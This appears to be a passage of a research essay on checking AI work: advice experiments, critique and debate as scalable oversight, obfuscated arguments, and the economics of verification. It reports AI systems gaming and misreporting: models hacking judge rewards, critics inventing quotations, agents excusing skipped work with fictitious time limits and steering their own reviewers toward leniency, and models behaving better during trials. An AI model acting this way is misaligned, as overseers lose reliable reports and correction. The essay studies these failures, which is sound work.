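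Strategic advice also involves inventing options. A forecaster can compare releasing a fix on Friday with releasing it on Monday, but someone has to think of releasing it to 1% of customers first. The company can easily check that idea once someone suggests it, but scoring people on their predictions doesn't reward the person who thought of it.

### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without AI advice by giving it to only half of a large group. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes such a trial with small businesses in Kenya. Half of the 640 owners could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions through WhatsApp, while the others received a training guide. The researchers then tracked sales and profits.

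On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. It lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing poorly by nearly 10%, but may have raised that of businesses that had been doing well by over 15%. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers report that both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but the weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices, while the stronger ones picked ideas that suited their business, such as selling cold drinks to customers waiting at a car wash.

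The trial took place in 2023, so it doesn't show how good current models' advice is. Its evidence about people will stay relevant longer. Some owners couldn't tell which suggestions would help them, and a model trained on their choices would have learned to give more of the advice that hurt them. The trial also shows that researchers can test business advice by its outcomes when hundreds of similar firms take part.

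Newer models may also tend to produce generic ideas. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave several models seven common strategic choices. The models mostly chose fashionable answers, such as long-term over short-term strategies, even when the researchers changed the details of the company. The researchers didn't measure business results, but the same advice is unlikely to be right in all circumstances.

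*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes a study in which nearly 300 executives and managers predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the others talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were less accurate than the other group's. All the forecasts concerned one company's shares, so the more optimistic group might have done better if the price had risen faster. The increase in confidence didn't depend on how the price later moved, and such confidence would make a poor training signal.

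People don't always trust AI too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that tested a replica of a military targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether the strike is justified, and a system trained to win approval could learn to add detail whether or not its advice was sound.

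In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested people on a task with known answers. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. They randomized whether the advice was correct. A comparison group of 702 members of the public, similar in age and education to the cadets, followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials.

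The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, possibly because of military training. But the cadets had also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so an adviser that exaggerated its testing could have misled them.

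Researchers could tell good advice from bad in these experiments because the aircraft task had a right answer and the Kenyan trial included hundreds of businesses. None of the experiments involved ministers deciding national policy.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Two advisers can agree on every forecast and still give opposite advice. Suppose both expect a tax reform to make richer households £600 million better off and poorer households £200 million worse off. One adviser gives a pound lost by a poorer household twice the weight of a pound gained by a richer one, and calculates a net benefit of £200 million (600 − 2 × 200). The other gives it four times the weight, and calculates a net loss of £200 million (600 − 4 × 200).

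If the forecasts are right, both advisers will get the same Brier score. More data can't show whether the correct weight is two or four. But evidence could settle a disagreement about whether poorer households would lose £200 million or £50 million, if researchers could separate the reform's effects from everything else that happened.

Real disputes mix disagreements about forecasts with disagreements about values. An adviser who dislikes the reform may give a pessimistic forecast instead of openly defending a high weight for poorer households. Scoring forecasts over many decisions discourages this, because exaggeration worsens the adviser's record.

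Shereshevsky's essay on military AI describes a similar division. The laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but don't require them to attack every one. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Investigators could later check whether the system had identified each target correctly. Even if every identification were correct, commanders would still have to decide how much lawful destruction to cause.

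For the tax reform, an adviser can at least show the minister what the choice depends on. The gains and losses balance when a pound counts three times as much for a poorer household as for a richer one. If the adviser's memo gives the forecasts and this break-even weight, the minister can make the value judgment, and other people can later score the forecasts. An adviser who just calls the reform "beneficial" hides that judgment, and a minister who already favours the reform may approve it without noticing.

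## Methods for improving human judgment of AI work

Researchers want AI models to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, an approach called scalable oversight. If a minister overlooks a value judgment hidden in a memo, for example, a model could point it out, as a second adviser who had read the memo closely could. Important work would still depend on human judges, as the critics expect, but the judges would be harder to mislead.

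### Three ways to examine a research report

Suppose an AI agent at the software company writes a 60-page report recommending a switch to a new outage predictor. In a test on 100 past outages, the new predictor caught 88 and the old one caught 70. But 60 of those outages were also in the new predictor's training data, under different record numbers. It caught all 60 of them but only 28 of the other 40, or 70%, so it is probably no better than the old one. The research director has an afternoon to decide and doesn't know about the copies.

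In **critique**, a second model looks for flaws in the work. It flags outage 4417 in the test file as the same crash as outage 9032 in the training file. The director opens both records and sees that the server and time match to the second. Confirming the flaw takes a minute, although the director might have needed a week to find it. If the second model flags nothing, the director learns much less, because it may have missed a flaw.

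In **decomposition**, the director splits the decision into smaller questions. A program can check whether the new predictor caught more of the test outages by counting them, and whether those outages were absent from its training data by comparing times and servers. An engineer has to judge whether next year's outages will resemble the test outages, and the director can split that question again if it is still too hard. The method fails if nobody thinks to ask about the training data, just as the doctor's rubric failed because it left out the choice of painkiller.

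In **debate**, one model defends the report, another attacks it, and the director picks the winner. The attacker says the test outages were in the training data. The defender replies that the agent removed all duplicates. The attacker answers that it removed only records with identical numbers, and cites records 4417 and 9032. The director again has to compare only two records, but an attacker who invented a flaw would now face an opponent with a reason to expose it. Developers can also use the verdict as a reward in training, hoping that honest arguments will win more often and the models will learn to make them.

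### Settling a long argument by checking one step

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, with a mathematical argument that it could greatly increase how much a judge can check. Suppose the defender claims that a calculation with 1,024 steps gives a certain result, and the director has time to check only one step. The defender states the intermediate result after step 512. If the final result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains a mistake, and the attacker picks that half. They repeat the process on the chosen half, and after ten rounds only one step is left for the director to check. A calculation with a million steps would need 20 rounds.

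If the defender is right, every step it gives will pass. If it is wrong, an attacker who always picks a faulty half will lead the director to a faulty step. With ideal debaters, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is showing that no selection of refunds adds up to £100. No known method gives a short proof of this in every case.

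The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the attacker always knows which half is faulty. It also assumes that the director judges the last step correctly.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

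Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published them. A debater who wants to deny this can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could use the answers to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than the quick test. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

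They also give a recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. The debater then supports that sub-claim with another one chosen the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, the probability that ten sub-claims are all true is about 1 in 1,000. Neither debater needs to know which sub-claims are false.

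The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because a critic can claim that even a correct one contains a mistake somewhere. Random checks help only if the argument is robust. If one mistake in 1,000 steps would ruin the conclusion, 44 random checks have a 4.4% chance of finding it. If the conclusion would survive unless at least 100 steps were wrong, 44 checks would expose a failed argument about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify this way. An expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

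### Rules that penalise hidden flaws

One answer is to make the defender write out everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but debaters must supply the full argument in a form people can judge. For the outage report, the documentation would have to answer every plausible criticism in advance, which would give up much of the saving that made debate attractive.

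In their new protocol, a prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Suppose the outage report depends on 20 sub-claims, all of which must be true. The estimator suspects a mistake but can't find it, so it gives each sub-claim a 95% chance. If the chances are independent, the whole report has only a 36% chance of being right (0.95²⁰). If the prover can't locate the mistake either, it has no reliable way to show which probability is wrong. The estimator can therefore win without finding the mistake, using computing power comparable to the prover's.

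An honest prover with good evidence can show that 95% is too low. But it can still lose if every argument it can find is unstable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities would change the conclusion. The protocol rejects all unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. This rule is sensible for a safety assessment, but it could leave a developer unable to approve a safe model. The proof had to be corrected after three of the paper's authors found that an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

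Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to follow this protocol on reading questions with known answers, using more capable models to judge the final sub-claims. The prover and estimator exploited weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of reasoning truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training. However, their debaters started from a model with only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what larger models would learn.

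### Experiments with human judges

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether a judge has improved, so all the experiments below used them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries in 2022 and in code in 2024, although the models also invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise.

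Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a text. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped judges who couldn't see the text being debated, but debates argued by GPT-4 did not. Such judges may benefit because the debaters quote the right passages, which is different from helping judges reason about evidence they already have.

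Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, of 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, then saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue one side or both, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

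| Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual verdicts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, groups voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, groups voting with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from chance. The debate judges also started below 50%, so guessing again would have brought some improvement. Voting worked better, but each verdict took several people's time. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing, much as discussion alone did not improve agreement in TASTE. Judges' confidence was informative, as 74% of individual verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct.

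Carro and colleagues' debaters had no training in how to win over these judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. The researchers gave these rhetorical tricks to the right and wrong sides equally often. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

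The study can't show which trick worked, since none had a clear effect on its own. The researchers also kept only debates in which the trick had moved at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debater might do less harm. But a model trained for thousands of steps would search for tricks more thoroughly than the researchers did.

### Experiments with weaker models as judges

Human verdicts are too slow for most training runs, so researchers often use a weaker model as the judge instead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Later papers describe the 2024 results as mixed when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

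Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps by pairing stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and did nothing in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic and did less checking of its own. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with fewer steps.

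Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that helps human judges will also help model judges, or the reverse.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts puts more pressure on the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge model. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model learned to insert text that imitated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

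In the debate version, the same network also learned to act as a critic. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program rewarded correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap between the judge model and the automatic check. Accuracy also stayed near its peak. This may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

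The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote at great length and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. It still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations. A rebuttal from the solver helped in that case, which suggests that longer debates are useful mainly when the judge can do little alone. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

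Judges can also accept wrong answers that involve no elaborate trick. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploited judge models with no special training, and that the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions to school-level mathematics problems.

Failure on tasks with known answers is strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence that it will work elsewhere. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) argues that if training on debate can't help on checkable tasks, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzy ones. Kenton and colleagues regard transfer to tasks without known answers as the most important open question. A judge can work through a disputed step in mathematics, but the disputed step in a strategic memo may be a prediction about a competitor, and the judge may be unable to tell a persuasive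 falsehood from good advice.

### When reviewers believe the write-up

Greenblatt's experience, described in his essay for Redwood Research, suggests how AI reviewers fail on larger projects. Agents that had skipped part of a task sometimes blamed a time limit that didn't exist, and reviewers often accepted such excuses. Occasionally an agent's write-up persuaded a reviewer even though Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done. Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated achieved less but looked better.

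It also matters who requests the review. When agents started their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that led to gentler reviews. In another case, an agent wrote multi-step questions and accidentally included parts of the answers in them. When asked to show some examples, it presented them without comment, and it identified the problem only when Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues.

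For the outage report, the director should personally start the reviewer, give it both the report and the data, and tell it to check for overlap between training and test records. Elasky and colleagues found a similar condition, that a judge must verify claims instead of repeating them. But a director who already suspects an overlap needs much less help.

### Hard sub-questions and connected answers

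Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to using these methods for alignment research. Irving, a co-author, helped propose debate, one of the methods they question.

One objection is that some sub-questions will need the same contested judgment as the original question. For example, a safety assessment of a new model might depend on how well the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the new one. Experts may disagree about that no matter how finely someone divides the rest of the argument. The original debate theory assumes that a person can answer the final question clearly and correctly.

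Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the parts may have to be much easier. Suppose the director would judge the outage report correctly 60% of the time. If the decision instead depends on getting ten independent sub-questions right, 90% accuracy on each gives only about a 35% chance of success, and 95% accuracy just matches the original 60%. If the debaters choose the right point to dispute, debate avoids some of this loss because the director rules only on that point.

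The other objection, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to put the answers back together. The conclusion of a deductive argument follows if every step is right, but a safety assessment combines probabilities, and ten studies that share an assumption may provide little more evidence than one.

Researchers have partial solutions. Safety engineers already draw networks showing which findings depend on which, but they can only include connections they know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new studies, but if the original ones all shared a mistaken assumption, the new ones could score well by preserving it. Prover-estimator debate would reject an assessment that depended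 on precise probabilities. This would protect against some false approvals but wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

If a method helped non-experts correctly combine connected pieces of evidence on questions that experts can answer, that would support using debate for safety assessments much more than another success in mathematics would.

### Better approval and new checks

In the outage report, critique and debate both lead to a fact the director can look up. An engineer can then write a program that compares every test record with the training data and run it on all future reports. This lets an automatic check cover part of a hard-to-check task, much as discovering the double refund led to a new test.

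No such program can determine whether next year's outages will resemble last year's. Critique and debate give the director better arguments on that question, but the decision still depends on human approval. That approval may be good enough for a choice the company can reverse, especially if several people vote and set aside cases they have little confidence in.

Human judgment this inaccurate is much less adequate as a training signal. If judges were right 57.6% of the time on both good and bad work, and their mistakes were random, a developer would need about 43 times as many verdicts as with perfect judges (1/0.152²). At 65.3%, the developer would need about 11 times as many, though each verdict takes a whole group. The detective experiment suggests that the mistakes are not random, since the same tricks swayed many judges in the same direction, and collecting more verdicts can't correct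 a shared bias.

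## How much important work can be checked

Weak human judgment would matter little if programs could check nearly all important work. The share they can check depends on whether one counts hours worked, money earned or harm at stake, and for the same project the share can differ greatly between these measures.

### Hours, wages and harm

Suppose the software company spends 1,000 hours building a filter that blocks fraudulent payments. Engineers spend 950 of those hours on code and data, which programs can check against tests and records of past fraud. Managers spend the other 50 deciding whether the filter should stop as much fraud as possible or keep the company's total losses low, which means letting some fraud through to avoid turning away honest customers. If they wrongly choose to stop as much fraud as possible, the filter can pass every test while honest customers leave for a competitor,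 mostly without complaining.

Counted by hours, 95% of the project is checkable. If engineers cost £60 an hour and managers £150, the checkable share of the wage bill is 88%. Counting by harm requires a definition of stakes. They depend on what an error costs, how likely it is to go unnoticed, and how much of the damage people can undo:

stakes = C × [u + (1 − u) × r]

Here C is the damage if nobody notices the error, u is the chance that nobody notices it, and r is the share of the damage that remains if somebody does.

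| | Fault in the code | Wrong aim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over a year if nobody notices (C) | £200,000 | £2 million |
| Chance that nobody notices (u) | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the cost that nobody can undo (r) | 10% | 50% |
| **Stakes** | £29,000 | £1.6 million |
| Chance of making the error | 50% | 10% |
| **Expected harm** | £14,500 | £160,000 |

On these invented figures, the checkable work accounts for only 8% of the expected harm. That share would be very different for a project with an obvious purpose, such as repairing the payment bug. But a survey of working hours could correctly show that programs can check almost everything the company does, even if nearly all the risk came from the work they can't check.

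### What people can afford to check

Some work is possible to check but too expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for each task in an economy. One is the cost of having AI do the task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The other is the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to verify = wage × delay / experience

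The delay is how long it takes to learn whether a result is good, which ranges from milliseconds for some coding errors to years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can judge sooner but cost more. If an expert has four times a junior's experience and earns three times the wage, verification by the expert costs 25% less than by the junior. At six times the wage, it costs 50% more.

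Catalini and colleagues use the two costs to sort tasks into four groups. The numbers below are illustrative and assume an economy with 100 tasks.

| | People can afford to verify | People can't afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than people** | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 | Runaway Risk Zone: 30 |
| **AI is not cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone: 10 | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 |

Of every 100 tasks, AI can do 70 cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 40 meet both conditions, so the "verifiable share" is 40%. The "measurability gap" is the share AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to verify, or 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. The gap understates the problem in this case, because companies have a reason to hand AI the 30 tasks that it can do cheaply but they can't afford to verify.

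The classification applies to tasks rather than occupations, since Catalini and colleagues argue that one profession can include tasks on both sides of the boundary. Their model gives reasons to expect the gap to widen but doesn't measure how much work falls into each group. It counts every task equally, so a treaty has the same weight as an invoice. The formula also counts the expert's wage for the whole delay, although an investor can do other work while waiting to see how a company turns out. Catalini and colleagues reply that the investor is responsible for the outcome throughout. That responsibility is a real cost, but it depends much more on the size of the investment than on the investor's wage.

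Their argument about incentives is more convincing. Suppose a check costs £10,000 and prevents an expected loss of £50,000, of which £45,000 would fall on customers. The company saves £5,000 by skipping the check, but the company and its customers together lose £40,000. Some work that people could check will therefore go unchecked unless the law makes companies pay for the harm.

Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can verify AI's work, because AI is taking over the junior jobs where they would have learned to do so. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, their paper cites research finding that employment among younger workers in roles exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. The fall fits the prediction, but it doesn't show how many experts there will be in 20 years, or whether people will find other ways to train them.

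### The backlog in science

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined records of AI use with a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

In a survey of scientists, 41% reported a growing backlog, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, though some accounts say nearly half. About 44% reported that the main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may have included too many frequent users of AI.

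Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of that checking would still come out five hours and 15 minutes ahead.

A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when each one is as easy to check as before. If a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and AI raises the number of new ones from 10 to 15, it will have 60 untested hypotheses after a year. It will run as many experiments as before but test only 67% of new hypotheses instead of all of them, so someone will have to choose which 10 to test each month. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. He thinks AI could help to rank them, but people would still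 have to decide how to weigh a cheap test of a minor idea against an expensive test of an important one.

Results are much harder to check in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and the search for better programs, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Testing a prediction about what a protein does, for example, requires a laboratory experiment. Robots can do some of this work, but the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that they were mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals was much harder to automate.

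About half of the surveyed scientists said AI encouraged them to pursue safer projects in their own work. If safer projects are also easier to test, the share of science that can be checked could rise because researchers are avoiding hard questions.

### Forecasts about the uncheckable part

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. That prediction could come true whether such tasks make up 90% of important work or 10%.

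*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports a broader forecast by Amodei, who gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. One of his remaining doubts was about tasks that are hard to verify. He thought models already generalised well beyond checked tasks, and that if this wasn't enough, they would still be able to do everything verifiable. That would transform the economy, but people would still have to judge the rest, as in the future the critics describe. According to the same commentary, more work is verifiable than one might think if parts of larger tasks are counted. This is probably right if work is measured in hours, but the fraud filter shows that the share of hours that can be checked may reveal little about harm.

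Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates AI research from the work of making AI safe, and called AI research "pretty verifiable" in an interview with Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*). A developer can set a model thousands of small tasks, such as training a little network on eight chips or finding a bug planted in a training program. Researchers can also see partial progress. Someone trying to make training twice as fast knows when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is.

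Greenblatt thinks the least verifiable part of AI research is deciding how to run very large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. The company can make these decisions easier to check by training smaller models and running more experiments, but the final model will perform somewhat worse. Safety work also depends on subtle judgments, such as which risks a new training method might create later. He thinks companies find it much easier to hire someone who can improve part of their training process than someone who can think carefully about those risks.

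Patel objected that skill at small, self-contained tasks might not carry over to running a business or negotiating a trade deal. Greenblatt expected much of it to carry over, and he also argued that AI could transform the world without political skill if it were good enough at designing chips, robots and factories. If he is right, checkable work could produce most of the economic value. It would also raise the stakes of deciding whether to trust the systems running the factories, and that decision is hard to check.

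### The single-digit figure

Anthropic claimed in mid-2026 that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This seems to suggest that people already make few of the important choices in AI research.

Anthropic described setting direction as a "single-digit fraction of work" and considered what would happen if people spent most of their time on it while Claude did everything else. The figure measures how much of the work involves choosing a direction, not how much depends on that choice.

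Anthropic's own data also show why it would be premature to hand over these choices. Claude Mythos Preview's 64% success rate at suggesting next steps came only from moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's step was good, and the judge model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If all moments were of these two kinds and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to take detours 68% of the time for its suggestions to be better in half of all cases.

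### Handing the judgment to AI

People may still stop being the judges because they can't keep up. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. People had missed those bugs, so the AI reviewer is a useful addition, but it would have missed the other two thirds too.

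Anthropic could measure this because the incidents had revealed the bugs. Suppose the software company tests two AI judges on 1,000 old release decisions with known results, and each gets about 900 right. The company then asks both whether to enter a new market, and they disagree. The company can't tell from their records which to believe, so someone has to choose. If the manager picks the judge whose reasoning she finds more persuasive, the company depends on her approval again, and developers selling such judges have a reason to make them persuasive.

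Delegation therefore shifts human judgment from making each decision to choosing the judge. This can be an improvement, because a company can spend months choosing a judge that will make thousands of decisions. But it also concentrates the risk. If 500 managers each make one decision and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 50 decisions will be wrong. If one AI judge makes all 500 and has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes them all wrong, the expected number is also 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 500. A society can recover more easily from 50 scattered mistakes than from 500 at once.

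A second AI can check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. The warning matters less for flaws that are easy to confirm, such as the duplicate records in the outage report.

Greenblatt hopes that capable AI systems honestly trying to do a good job will take over safety research and the oversight of their successors, but he also describes how this could fail. The systems might write risk reports that resemble what people would have written, without questioning their own assumptions. Or they might give a justified warning, and the company might decide it had trained them on too many disaster scenarios and train the warnings away. The company would then be relying on its own opinion while believing it had an independent judge.

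Some decisions, such as how much weight to give poorer households in the tax reform, require authority as well as accuracy. A government could ask an AI to infer the right weight from what voters say they want. The government would then have to choose which voters to ask and how to combine their answers, and those are political decisions too.

### Changing the decision

People can also redesign a decision to make its results easier to check. Instead of applying the fraud filter to everyone, the company could try it on a random 5% of customers for a month and compare the rate at which they leave with the rate among other customers. If a wrong aim would cost £2 million over a year, the trial puts about £8,300 at risk. If the trial reveals a wrong aim 80% of the time, and nobody ever notices in the remaining cases, the expected harm from a wrong aim falls from £160,000 to about £41,000.

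The trial works only if the company measures the right result. Managers who think the filter should stop as much fraud as possible may judge the trial by how much fraud it stopped and consider it a success. They will count the customers who leave only if someone suspects that losing honest customers might matter.

Making a decision reversible has a similar weakness. Suppose the company keeps its old filter ready and finds a way to win back every lost customer, so that r is zero. The stakes of a wrong aim fall only from £1.6 million to £1.2 million, because there is still a 60% chance that nobody notices the mistake. If monitoring had already cut that chance to 10%, the same change would reduce the stakes from £1.1 million to £200,000. A company therefore gains much more from being able to reverse a decision if it also monitors for signs that the decision was wrong.

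Staged release, where a company starts with a few customers and gradually adds more, usually reveals common problems but can miss rare ones. If a fault seriously harms one customer in 10,000, a first stage with 2,000 customers has only an 18% chance of revealing it. A full release to 200,000 customers would harm about 20. The first stage could also mislead the company if the product is an AI model that recognises the trial and behaves better during it.

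Other decisions are hard to divide into stages. A country can't join a currency union with 5% of its economy. It can try a tax reform in one region, but people may avoid the tax by moving to another region, which would be harder if the tax applied everywhere. Faster research doesn't remove every delay. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner.

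Governments can still make some large decisions easier to correct. A law can expire after five years unless parliament renews it, and a treaty can allow its members to leave. But by the time a government wants to leave, companies may have moved factories and workers may have changed careers because of the treaty, and withdrawing won't reverse those choices.
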